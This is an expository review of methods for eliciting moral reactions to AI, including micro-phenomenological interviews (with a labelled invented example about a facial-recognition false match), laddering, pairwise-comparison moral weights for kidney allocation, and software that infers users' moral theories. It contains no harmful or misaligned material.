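People still slip into commenting on an experience instead of describing it. Practitioners call explanations, judgements and background information "satellites", and the interviewer's job is to lead the person from these back to something they did or felt at the time. Boelsbjerg, for example, said that her good example "is a very resourceful interview" and that she had used it in a presentation. Heimann suspected that this was a later comment, because it was abstract and Boelsbjerg had switched from the past tense to the present. Without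 expressing any doubt, she asked how Boelsbjerg had experienced this at that moment. Boelsbjerg replied that the presentation had probably come to mind a bit later, as an additional justification. The present tense can indicate either reliving or later comment. "I see her walking" suggests that the person is reliving a scene, whereas "it is a good interview" is more likely to be a present opinion.

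The interviewer first establishes the rough order of events, then goes back to particular moments for detail. Knowing the order helps rule out causes. For example, if an interviewee's stomach lurched before a guard touched a suspect, the touch did not cause it.

The interviewer then reads the account back in the interviewee's own words and encourages him to interrupt. A paraphrase would add her interpretation, and hearing his own words may help him recall more of the experience. When Heimann did this, Boelsbjerg interrupted to say that she had gone back and checked her two choices after making them, a stage she had left out at first. Heimann had also asked her to say when she was unsure, since doubt can mean that someone has reached the limit of what they remember.

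Finally, the analyst compares accounts. She removes the satellites and any answers that the interviewer may have prompted, puts the remaining passages in chronological order, and gives them more general labels. Rivière and colleagues did this with 14 people who had stood at a virtual height while the researchers disturbed them with sights, sounds and touches. They modelled 57 moments when these people stopped feeling present in the virtual world and found four patterns, including interruptions that people thought about and others that they dismissed. An analyst who only collects themes from the transcripts tends to miss such patterns, because a list of themes does not record the order of events.

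### An invented interview about a false match

The following interview is invented. Ruth works at a supermarket till. Yesterday the facial recognition system at the door matched a regular customer to a photo of a banned shoplifter, and she saw the alert on a tablet beside her. She knew at once that it was the wrong man.

The interviewer asks Ruth if she is willing to go back in her mind to just before the alert and say what is around her. Ruth says she is holding a net of oranges and the freezer behind her is humming. She adds that these systems are always getting people wrong. The interviewer doesn't follow this up and asks what happens first when the tablet buzzes. "I look down," Ruth says, "and there are two photos, and one of them is Mr Hale. He comes in every Thursday."

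The interviewer then makes a mistake. "Were you angry that it was so biased?" she asks. "I suppose I was," says Ruth. "Yes. It's biased." The interviewer has suggested both a feeling and a wrong, and Ruth has accepted both. The interviewer says that "angry" and "biased" were her words, not Ruth's, and asks Ruth to forget them. She goes back to the last thing Ruth described for herself: "You look down, and there are two photos, and one of them is Mr Hale. What happens then?"

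Ruth puts a hand on her stomach. "There's a sort of drop, here." The guard walks over to Mr Hale. "And he starts opening his bag. Nobody's asked him to. He's looking for his receipt." The interviewer asks what it is like for her when he opens his bag. "It goes tight," Ruth says, touching her throat. "I want to say something and I don't." After a while she says, "The machine buzzes, and he's the one who has to prove it."

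When the interviewer reads this back, she says that Ruth's stomach dropped when the guard walked over. Ruth corrects her, saying that the feeling came with the photos. Last, the interviewer asks whether Ruth had the thought about having to prove it in the shop or is having it now. "The tightness was in the shop," says Ruth. "I think I'm finding the words now."

| Ruth's words | What the coder does with them | Code |
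|---|---|---|
| These systems are always getting people wrong | Sets them aside as a general comment | Opinion of the technology |
| "I suppose I was... It's biased" | Discards them as the answer to a leading question | None |
| "A sort of drop, here" | Keeps them as a bodily feeling from the event | Stomach, falling, on recognising the customer |
| "It goes tight... I want to say something and I don't" | Keeps them as a bodily feeling and an urge from the event | Throat, tight, as the customer looks for his receipt |
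| "He's the one who has to prove it" | Keeps them as an interpretation from the interview | Perceived wrong: an accused person has to prove his innocence |

The coder cannot infer a perceived wrong from a tight throat alone, since Ruth's throat might have tightened because she was afraid of her manager. The coder can link the feeling to the wrong because both concern the same event, the customer's search for his receipt, and because Ruth connected them herself. This link is still a hypothesis about what moved her. A researcher could test whether the same event moves other people by giving them two versions of the story, one in which the customer looks for his receipt and one in which the guard compares the photos and leaves him alone.

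An analyst following the usual rules would drop the last row, because a judgement reached during the interview is a satellite. This makes sense in research on how experiences unfold, but a researcher studying moral intuitions would lose much of what she wanted to learn. In *Articulating Felt Senses for More-Than-Human Design*, Núñez-Pacheco and Rosén (2024) interviewed each other about technology and kept reflective remarks, because these often explained how a feeling had arisen. Keeping them seems reasonable for moral reactions too, provided the coder records what Ruth felt in the shop separately from what she concluded the next day.

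### Felt sense, felt ethics and laddering

The philosopher Eugene Gendlin used the term "felt sense" for a bodily feeling about a situation that a person has not yet put into words. An example from Núñez-Pacheco and Rosén is the nagging feeling that you have forgotten something. Anger is not a felt sense, because we already have a word for it, but a felt sense may include anger. Gendlin and the psychologist Carl Rogers had noticed that therapy worked better for patients who consulted their bodily feelings as they looked for meaning. In Gendlin's technique, Focusing, a person attends to such a feeling, sets aside the obvious labels, and tries out words until some seem to fit. Finding them often brings relief, like remembering a forgotten word.

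A listener trained in Focusing would spend longer on Ruth's tight throat. If he asked whether "angry" was the right word, she might say no, it was more like watching somebody shrink. That would suggest humiliation, which the invented interview missed. Focusing is useful when somebody strongly feels that something is wrong but has no name for it, while the micro-phenomenological interview is better for establishing what happened and in what order. But the relief of finding a word that seems to fit is weak evidence that the word is right. Nobody can confirm that "shrink" was the right word for what Ruth felt, the way somebody could confirm a forgotten name she had remembered. She might be just as relieved by any explanation that ended her discomfort.

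Felt ethics is for designers who want to examine their own moral reactions. In *Felt Ethics*, Garrett, Popova and colleagues (2023) recommend that designers practise noticing their bodily and ethical responses as they work, and keep in mind the limits of their own bodies and experience. They also recommend that designers make their ethical choices visible so that others can criticise them. Their example is a tap that lets people appreciate the flow of water with their bodies. They use it to discuss how a designer's sensibilities depend on other people, politics and technology as well as on the designer's own body. They say that felt ethics is not a method in itself and should accompany other methods.

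A team building a face search program might therefore stand in front of its own camera until the program identifies one of them as a suspect, and notice what they want to do next. This could make them more careful, but they would not learn from it how Mr Hale felt, and they may not feel very much if no guard has ever followed any of them around a shop.

Garrett and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Shusterman, who argues that reasoning alone cannot defeat racism because the hostility is rooted in bodily discomfort. If he is right, interviewers have a reason to be wary of treating feelings as moral evidence. A guard who says that a customer gave him a bad feeling may be describing the feeling accurately, but it may come from his own prejudice.

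In laddering, which market researchers often use, the interviewer asks why something matters, then why that answer matters, until the person reaches a value she cannot explain further. Ruth might say that Mr Hale's search for his receipt matters because he had done nothing wrong. That matters because a shop should check before it accuses anyone, and checking matters because everybody deserves the benefit of the doubt. A designer could write down her last answer as a principle, whereas a micro-phenomenological interview will seldom provide one.

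However, each "why" is a request for a justification, so the answers are better evidence of what Ruth is prepared to defend than of what moved her at the till. Somebody who has run out of reasons may also make one up to satisfy a persistent interviewer. The earlier answers are often more useful than the final ones, which can be so general that people with quite different complaints all end up at "fairness".

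A researcher can use more than one of these techniques with the same person. Trevor Hogan, one of the experts Prpa and colleagues interviewed, starts with a repertory grid, a relative of laddering that produces short labels for people's experiences. He ends with a micro-phenomenological interview to explore the experiences behind those labels. The opposite order is probably safer for moral reactions, because once Ruth has said that everybody deserves the benefit of the doubt, she may remember the moment in a way that fits that principle.

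### Training and time

Laddering needs fairly little training, since the main question hardly changes. Felt ethics takes no fixed amount of time, because designers are supposed to keep practising it throughout their work. Focusing and micro-phenomenology both normally need a second person who is practised at listening.

Prpa and colleagues interviewed five experts, all of whom had taken formal training in micro-phenomenology and agreed that it was only a first step. Hogan practised for nearly a year and a half before he ran a study, conducting perhaps 200 interviews that he never intended to publish. At half an hour each, those would have taken 100 hours. He may have been unusually thorough, but it is hard to avoid leading questions while watching somebody's gestures and keeping track of the order of events.

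Interviewees need much less preparation. Heimann and colleagues say that beginners can take part if the interviewer introduces the technique carefully, ideally with a practice interview about something unrelated. People who meditate or have done such interviews before tend to give more detail, but recruiting them makes the sample less typical.

A full interview typically takes 30 to 60 minutes according to Prpa and colleagues, although Heimann's took much longer. Thirty interviews would give a good chance of hearing a reason that one person in ten would mention. They would take 15 to 30 hours at the usual length, or 105 hours at Heimann's, not including transcription. Software may eventually reduce this time. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI interviewer developed with Russell Hurlburt, who founded a related technique for sampling people's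 experiences at random moments.

### What a sensor would add

If Ruth had been wearing a wristband that recorded her skin conductance, it might have helped with the timing. A rise just after she looked at the photos would fit her correction, and a rise only after the guard walked over would count against it.

The recording would not show which wrong Ruth perceived, or whether she perceived one at all, since the buzz of the tablet or fear for her job could also have made her sweat. Rivière and colleagues note in their review that researchers have also linked skin conductance to how present people feel in virtual reality. A measure that responds to both virtual heights and low offers of money seems unlikely to identify a particular injustice. A flat line would not mean that Ruth did not mind, either, because people in the ultimatum game turned down unfair offers on a stranger's behalf without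 any rise in skin conductance.

Sensors are most useful when they record what the person is describing. Prpa and colleagues mention a study of breathing in virtual reality in which researchers matched people's accounts with recordings of their breath along a timeline. No comparable recording exists for a thought such as that a man should not have to prove his innocence.

### Signs that an interview has failed

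The most common sign is that the person theorizes instead of describing an experience. Phrases such as "people always" or "systems like that" suggest that they have stopped describing the moment and are giving a general view. Marianna Obrist, another of the experts, can often tell from the way people look at her as they try to answer. The interviewer can bring the person back to the experience once or twice by repeating the last concrete thing they described. If the person still only theorizes, the interviewer has collected opinions and should report them as such.

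Petreca and her fellow expert Béatrice Cahour both failed when they tried interviewing in cafés, because noise and passers-by distracted people. Tiredness also makes answers less reliable, so Heimann ended her interview with Boelsbjerg when Boelsbjerg said it was getting hard to return to specific moments.

Another bad sign is when the person being interviewed repeats the interviewer's words. In a short conversation, it's easy to notice that Ruth got "biased" from the interviewer, but after an hour nobody will remember who said it first. The analyst should mark the first use of each important word in the transcript and ignore any that the interviewer used first. This takes a few minutes with a search function, but it won't catch suggestions the interviewer made by nodding or leaning forward whenever Ruth mentioned the machine.

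Coders may also disagree about what a passage means. One coder might take "I want to say something and I don't" as an objection to how the shop treated Mr Hale, while another takes it as guilt about Ruth's own silence. Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

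Suppose two coders sort 50 passages according to whether each contains an objection to the shop's conduct. They agree on 40, or 80%, and each finds an objection in 70% of the passages. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52. That is fairly modest for a study whose conclusions depend on the codes. A low kappa may mean the categories are vague, or that the interviewer stopped too soon and left the transcript ambiguous. Heimann and colleagues list agreement between analysts as one test of reliability, but they give no figure for it in their pilot study.

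### Whether the interview creates what it finds

Critics object that people who describe their experience may alter it or make it up. *Micro-Phenomenology as Experientially Based Access to Consciousness* (Tewes, 2023) describes several versions of this objection. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that reflecting on an experience, such as a thought or a pain, changes it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that scientists should treat reports of experience as fiction until independent evidence confirms them.

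Defenders of the interview reply to Schwitzgebel that mental events are too quick and complicated to watch as they occur, so the interviewer instead helps the person return to the same moment again and again, noticing a little more each time. This avoids the problem of interference but relies entirely on memory. Vermersch's answer draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who pointed out that when we listen to a melody, the notes just past are still present to us in a fading form. Vermersch believed that these traces never disappear and that a skilful interviewer can awaken them. Husserl's observation is convincing for a note that ended a second ago, but it gives much less support to the idea that Ruth's feelings at the till are still there the next day. Tewes himself calls this idea a conviction of the method.

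A better reply is that interviewers avoid the questions most likely to lead people to make things up. Heimann and colleagues point out that researchers in the classic confabulation experiments misled people and asked them why they made their choices. A micro-phenomenological interviewer instead asks open "how" questions. Petitmengin's experiment supports this reply, though only for recent choices between faces.

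Heimann and colleagues also accept part of the criticism. They say that a person in the interview re-enacts the experience without fully recovering the original, and that how the two differ remains an open question. They consider a description reliable to the extent that the interviewer and the interviewee did their tasks well. This is a sensible standard for judging interviewers, but a careful interview could meet it and still produce a false account.

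Researchers also look for consistency, both within one person's account and between people. But someone can repeat an invented story consistently, and reading it back to her may help to fix it in her mind. Agreement between people is stronger evidence, unless they have learned to talk in the same way. All five people in the pilot study judged their remembered interviews largely by a sense of connection with the other person, but all five were experienced in micro-phenomenology and became co-authors of the paper.

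Hogan's conversion to the method illustrates the difficulty. In a five-minute demonstration, Petitmengin had him recall the first time he saw his newborn child. He got goosebumps and became aware of things he had done during that first meeting that he had not remembered before. This persuaded him completely, but it might worry a sceptic, since people can have strong feelings about something they have only imagined, and nobody checked the new details.

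The shop's camera footage would show whether Mr Hale opened his bag before anyone asked him to. If Ruth is right about that, it is more reasonable to trust her about the order of her feelings, though the footage can't confirm the feelings themselves.

The charge is less serious for research on moral judgement than for research on consciousness. Without the interview, Ruth might never have thought about who has to prove what, but what she concluded is still her moral view if she agrees with it a week later. It would be a mistake, though, to report it as what she felt at the till.

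### The lack of studies on AI

Searches in October 2026 found no study that used micro-phenomenological interviews to examine moral reactions to AI. The closest example is one of the interviews that Núñez-Pacheco and Rosén conducted with each other. Núñez-Pacheco had put a leash on a telepresence robot (a screen on a wheeled pole that lets a distant person see and speak) and pulled it so that it bumped into her. She enjoyed this like a child with a toy. Then she recalled that the way the robot bounced back had briefly made it seem alive. "I feel like I should feel guilty," she said, and added that it was only a toy.

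As she went on, she noticed that the pole used to lift the robot felt like a neck. The person on the screen would not know that others in the room could see them being held by it, and she thought this took away their dignity. The interview led from a bodily feeling to a moral complaint, and the authors suggest designing the robot so that people can carry it another way. But a remote-controlled robot doesn't decide anything, and the evidence comes from one trained person talking to her co-author. Her memory also shifted. In the interview she pictured herself holding the pole, but when she reread it she recalled that other people at the workshop had lifted the robot this way.

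Other kinds of interview have also been used to study how people respond to AI. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes people's month-long conversations with a humanlike chatbot called Day, and how they experienced it before and after learning what it was doing. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about who should receive a donated kidney and whether AI could model such decisions. Since the chatbot study covers weeks of use and the kidney study considered opinions, neither can show what happens in the few seconds when a machine's decision first strikes somebody as wrong.

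## Inferring moral weights from choices

Interviews capture only what people can put into words. A researcher can instead show a person many pairs of options, ask which one in each pair is better, and use the answers to estimate how strongly each feature affects the person's choices. The resulting numbers are moral weights. Because people don't have to explain their choices, this method of pairwise comparison can detect influences they could not name. One example is the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which Cushman, Young and Hauser's volunteers mostly failed to give as a justification.

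The woman who heard about Robert Dillon's arrest could read 60 pairs of invented arrests and say which arrest in each pair was more unfair. The arrests would vary in whether the police hid evidence from the judge, whether the software made more mistakes with one group, and whether the man lost a month's wages. Several of these things happened together in Dillon's case, but if the researcher combines them at random in the invented arrests, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects her judgments.

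The weights can only cover features that the researcher thought to include. If the woman is bothered by the missing apology and no story mentions apologies, the weights won't reflect that. Interviews are a good source of features. Few researchers would think to vary whether a customer has to look for his receipt unless they had heard somebody like Ruth describe it.

### From answers to weights

The best-known use of pairwise comparison in machine ethics is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. As *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes it, participants decided whether an autonomous vehicle should harm its passengers or pedestrians. The researchers varied the scenarios, including who these people were, to see which features influenced the choice. Others later used the answers to train models that predict the judgements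 of individuals and groups.

To turn answers into weights, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that a person scores each option by multiplying its features by her weights and adding up the results. She usually chooses the option with the higher score, but the closer the scores are, the more often she chooses the other one. For two options A and B:

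ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = sum of [weight × (A's value − B's value)] over all features

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing A. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the person deciding gives a weight of 0.4 to each dependent and 0.2 to each year on the waiting list. Patient A has two more dependents, and patient B has waited three years longer.

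log odds of choosing A = 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 55%

If B had waited four years longer, the scores would be equal and the probability would be 50%. In practice, the researcher knows the choices but not the weights. She estimates the weights using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the values under which the person's answers are most probable.

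Weights of 0.4 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting mean that one dependent counts for as much as two years of waiting, but not that dependents matter more overall. If patients differ by up to two dependents and up to ten years of waiting, dependents can shift the log odds by at most 0.8 and waiting by 2, so waiting will decide more of the choices. The size of the weights also reflects how consistently somebody answers. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 makes the same trade-off between dependents and waiting, but would choose A 60% of the time. Researchers who want to compare what two people care about should therefore compare the ratios between their weights.

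### Asking the same question again

Researchers have studied this method closely using decisions about who should receive a kidney when there are more patients than organs. They have also proposed using the inferred weights to break ties in kidney exchanges. Most surveys ask each person each question only once, which makes sense only if people would give the same answer again.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make the same choice when shown the same pair of patients again. The researchers recruited people online for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding those who answered fewer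 than 300 questions.

When almost everyone preferred the same patient, people stuck to their choice about 99% of the time. Other pairs divided them. In one, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. People chose A 53% of the time. On the three divisive pairs in the second study, people departed from their own more frequent choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six repeated pairs.

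These percentages understate how inconsistent people are. Someone who chose A 17 times and B three times departed from her usual choice 15% of the time, but two of her 20 answers picked at random would differ 27% of the time. In the second study, two answers by the same person to a divisive pair would differ about a fifth of the time on average.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. People in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the pair above, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since one pair that differed in all five features still produced 99% stability. People changed their answers most when their weights gave the two patients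 similar scores.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers when a choice is close. A person with a 55% chance of choosing A should choose B 45% of the time, even if her weights never change. So changed answers alone do not show that people have changed their minds about what matters. They are still a practical problem, because they are most common on close choices, which are also the most informative. If one patient has a stronger claim to a kidney on every count, everybody would choose that patient, so the choice reveals almost nothing about the weights.

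#### Whether the weights change

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's way of deciding had changed by training a separate statistical model on each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an invented participant who always followed a fixed list of rules. The table gives the results of the second study.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
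|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% |
| All sessions of two different people | 73% |
| Two sessions of the invented participant | 89% |

In this comparison, people agree with themselves only slightly more than they agree with strangers. The gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because a model of one session learned from about 60 answers, while a model of all sessions learned from several hundred and so contained less random error.

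The invented participant is also a demanding standard, because she never wavered on a close call. Real people would waver even if their weights stayed constant, so their models would agree less than 89% of the time. The table is therefore weaker evidence of changing weights than it looks.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Patients now differed in up to eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They changed more often when the two patients scored similarly under their own weights, and when they took many features into account.

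Models of a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and, separately, on the stability of their session models. The 147 participants who were more stable on both measures relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 who were less stable on both kept using many features and shifting the weights between them.

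A participant who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what she thinks, or she may be tired of answering questions about kidneys. Her choices look the same either way, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a machine should follow her earlier answers or her later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices, although pairwise comparison was meant to avoid asking for reasons.

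Instability also makes people harder to predict. The researchers predicted held-out choices using a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network calculates the scores. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. The general public may be less steady and harder to predict than these figures suggest. Only about a third of the more than 1,200 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who dropped out may well have been less careful.

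### Weights that people report and weights that researchers infer

Asking people for their moral weights would be much quicker than inferring them, if people know what influences their decisions. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to score how much each feature influenced their decisions, rank the features, and describe their strategy in words. They then compared these reports with the importance of each feature in models of the person's choices.

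The scores fitted worst for people whose answers were most stable. These people relied on very few features but reported that several had influenced them. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and the rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference.

One explanation is that people overestimate how many features they consider. They may score a feature highly because they think it ought to matter, or because they would be embarrassed to admit that they chose who gets a kidney by looking at one number. But the reports could also be correct. Somebody who always chooses the patient with more years of life to gain, and looks at waiting time only when the years are equal, uses both features. If ties are rare, waiting time will hardly affect her choices, and the model will give it almost no weight.

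The 20 interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show what a list of weights can leave out. The interviewers asked members of the American public which features should matter, then had them choose between patients and explain their choices aloud. Many said that weighing up features was the closest description of what they did, but they could say only that one feature counted for more than another, without giving numbers. Their explanations also included several habits that do not fit the formula:

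- **Thresholds.** Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise adjusted a feature before using it. One woman or man with two children was, to some of them, no different from one with a single child, since what mattered was whether a child would lose a parent. Several counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought that dialysis became dangerous.
- **Shortcuts.** One participant looked at years of life first, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Another gave each patient a point for every advantage.
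- **Features that depend on each other.** Some thought that dependents mattered only if they were young. One gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways.

A Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 0.4 per dependent treats the step from no children to one as equal to the step from three to four. If someone cares only whether there are any children, the fitted weight will be too low for the first child and too high for the others. The model will also let enough dependents outweigh any number of years, which the participant who put years of life first would reject.

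During their interviews, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. In a survey that recorded only choices, such changes would have looked like inconsistency, but they seem more like the result of participants thinking the question through.

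These accounts deserve the same caution as other explanations, but here the researcher can check them against choices. If a participant really cares only about whether a patient has dependents, not how many, replacing a patient who has one child with a patient who has four should not change her choice.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model each person's decisions in two stages. First, a separate rule edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". The second stage combines the edited features, using the Bradley–Terry formula or a simpler method such as counting advantages. The program learns each person's editing rules from her choices. The researchers report that it predicts kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models and produces rules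 that people can read, so a participant could inspect her own model and object to it. However, accurate prediction does not prove that the model describes how she thinks, because different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices.

### Why single choices cannot reveal a wish for equal error rates

Suppose the woman wants face searches to go wrong equally often for every group. A researcher describes two false matches that are identical, except that one harms a member of group A and the other a member of group B, and asks which is worse. She cannot tell without knowing each group's error rate so far. If the program has been going wrong in 4% of searches for group A and 1% for group B, another error for group A widens the gap, but if the rates are reversed, the same error narrows it.

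In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) analyse moral priorities that concern a whole decision rule. They call a priority inseparable if what it favours in one case can depend on what the rule does in other cases. Two examples are egalitarianism, the wish that nobody should receive too little in the long run, and equal treatment, which requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in a trait such as race.

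Another standard is proportionality, the view that each group should bear an appropriate share of the harm or receive an appropriate share of the benefit. To judge a rule by this standard, someone has to add up the outcomes for each group over all the cases and compare the totals with a target. Equal error rates also require totals, in this case the number of errors in each group divided by the number of searches. In the official test of British police software, the gap in error rates between Black women and Black men appeared only in such totals, because a wrong face in the results of a single search looks like any other mistake.

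#### How the priority disappears

Suppose a researcher tries to infer a moral priority from single choices. Ann and Ben are to share two equally useful food parcels, which arrive one at a time. An egalitarian wants each of them to have one, so if asked who should get the first parcel, she would name whoever isn't getting the second. If she doesn't know who will get the second, she has equally strong reasons to choose Ann or Ben.

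If Ann is also the egalitarian's sister, and the egalitarian slightly prefers family, her answers will show only that preference. The researcher will conclude that she cares only about family and design a rule that gives Ann both parcels, which is close to the worst outcome by her own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons balance like this, no number of single comparisons can reveal how much weight the priority has.

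The reasons do not always balance, but then the answers can mislead. Suppose somebody thinks that Ann should get 60% of the parcels and Ben 40%, and judges each outcome by how far it misses these targets:

score = −(Ann's share − 0.6)² − (Ben's share − 0.4)²

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| One parcel each | −0.02 |
| Both to Ann | −0.32 |
| Both to Ben | −0.72 |

The respondent would most like Ann and Ben to get one parcel each. When she is asked about one parcel, she doesn't know who will get the other. If Ben will get the other, giving this one to Ann improves the score by 0.70. If Ann will get the other, giving this one to Ben improves the score by only 0.30. She therefore leans towards Ann for each parcel, and a researcher who takes her two answers at face value will give both to Ann.

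The proof assumes that people treat every possible pattern of other decisions alike. Real people probably picture the world as they believe it to be. Someone who has read that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women may say that a false match is worse when it harms a Black woman. Her belief would then affect her answers, but the researcher could misread the effect as a fixed weight on race. A program with that weight would keep giving Black women extra protection even after the gap in error rates had closed or reversed, which is not what she wanted.

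Researchers could address this by asking people to compare whole systems. One program might go wrong in 2% of searches for every group, and another in 1% for most groups but 4% for one. The woman would have the information she needs to choose between them, and by varying the numbers a researcher could estimate how much overall accuracy she would give up for equality. But percentages are less vivid than a man under arrest, so she may rely less on intuition and more on principles she has heard.

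Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in their own words and using those statements to interpret their choices. They leave the details to future work. The approach would help someone who can say she wants equal error rates, but it would be less helpful to someone whose sense of unfairness is still tacit.

### Letting people say that they cannot decide

Participants in the kidney studies had to choose one of the two patients. In the worked example, two extra dependents add 0.8 in favour of patient A, and three extra years of waiting add 0.6 in favour of patient B. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, 0.2, which gives a 55% probability of choosing A. The probability would be the same if the patients were alike except that A had waited one year longer, even though that choice involves one slight advantage rather than two serious competing claims.

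Flanigan and Si therefore keep the evidence for each option separate. If the evidence is strong on both sides and neither side clearly outweighs the other, the person is in conflict, as when a trolley will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers. If the evidence is weak on both sides, she is indifferent, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced answer doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference, or either of them from a firm conviction.

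In the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews, 18 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, or saying that a choice was hard. Eight did so in at least two of their three decisions. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Serious conflict is probably less common than the figure of 18 suggests. People hedge and correct themselves in ordinary conversation, and the interviewers had picked two of the three comparisons because earlier participants kept changing their answers to them.

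Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with random weights on five features to see how forced answers might worsen a program's decisions. The program asked each person the questions likely to reveal the most about their weights, and estimated the weights from the answers. Simulated people who were undecided had to pick somebody anyway. The table shows how much worse the program's later decisions were than the best available ones, judged by the person's true weights. The gap is given as a share of the difference between the best and worst options.

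| What the person did when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed her most important feature that clearly favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose whoever was most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so a designer could reasonably accept forced answers if the program only needs to make good decisions most of the time, but not if it may occasionally make a terrible one. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if somebody wants to publish them as a statement of what people value.

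In a second set of simulations, the simulated people could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the program estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale where the maximum is 2. The error was 0.16 when people were forced to choose, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when undecided answers were thrown away. Asking people which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference, so a single "I can't decide" button would be enough.

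The kidney example helps explain the improvement. If a person chooses the patient with two more dependents over the one who has waited three years longer, the researcher learns that a dependent counts for more than one and a half years of waiting. It could be two years or 20. If the person says that the two claims are too close to call, the researcher learns that a dependent counts for roughly one and a half years, which is much more precise. The improvement disappeared when simulated people were undecided about nearly everything.

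These results come from simulated people who report their indecision honestly, apart from some random error. Real participants might report indecision to avoid thinking, especially after comparing many pairs of patients. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this, and add that the benefit may be smaller when the questions come in a random order instead of being chosen by the program. They cite earlier kidney experiments in which people often used an option to report indecision, but frequent use does not show that they used it sincerely.

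Repeating some questions would provide a partial check. People who are torn should be undecided about roughly the same pairs a few days later. If the undecided button is removed, they should change their answers to those pairs more often than to others. Someone who presses the button out of boredom would probably press it more often as the session goes on, whichever patients are shown.

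## Interviews and questionnaires run by software

Software can ask the questions when human interviewers would take too long or aren't available. A skilled interviewer can spend an hour on one person's memory of a few seconds, so studies that rely on such interviews usually reach dozens of people at most. A company whose chatbot advises millions may want to hear from thousands of them. A care robot that adapts to its owner needs only the owner's views, but the owner is unlikely to have an interviewer at hand.

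### Finding a user's moral theory

The computer scientists Rautenbach and Keet designed Genet, a model that would let owners choose which moral theory their machine follows. Most owners could not make this choice, because they don't know the names of the theories. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes three prototypes that try to infer the choice from a person's answers. The options were utilitarianism, deontology, egoism (an act is right if it serves one's own interests) and divine command theory (an act is right if God commands it).

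- **Cognitive science.** The user rates 34 statements from published psychological scales, and the program compares the scores.
- **Human–computer interaction.** The user judges 31 short scenes, each of which involves a value such as care or loyalty. The program uses the answers to predict how willing the user would be to sacrifice one person for several.
- **Knowledge engineering.** The user reads a series of thought experiments and picks one of four principles to apply to each. The principle that the user picks most often wins.

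The second prototype relies on a formula from earlier research:

willingness to sacrifice = 3.25 − 0.21 × care − 0.09 × fairness + 0.04 × loyalty − 0.04 × authority − 0.16 × sanctity

One participant with a high score for caring about others got 1.32 overall, and the program labelled this person a deontologist. It labelled another participant, who had a lower care score but got 2.01 overall, a utilitarian. Seakgwa first set the cutoff at 2.70, the average in the earlier research, but lowered it to 1.58 because the program was finding implausibly few utilitarians. None of the nine people who used this prototype in the final test would have reached 2.70, so their labels depended heavily on his choice of cutoff.

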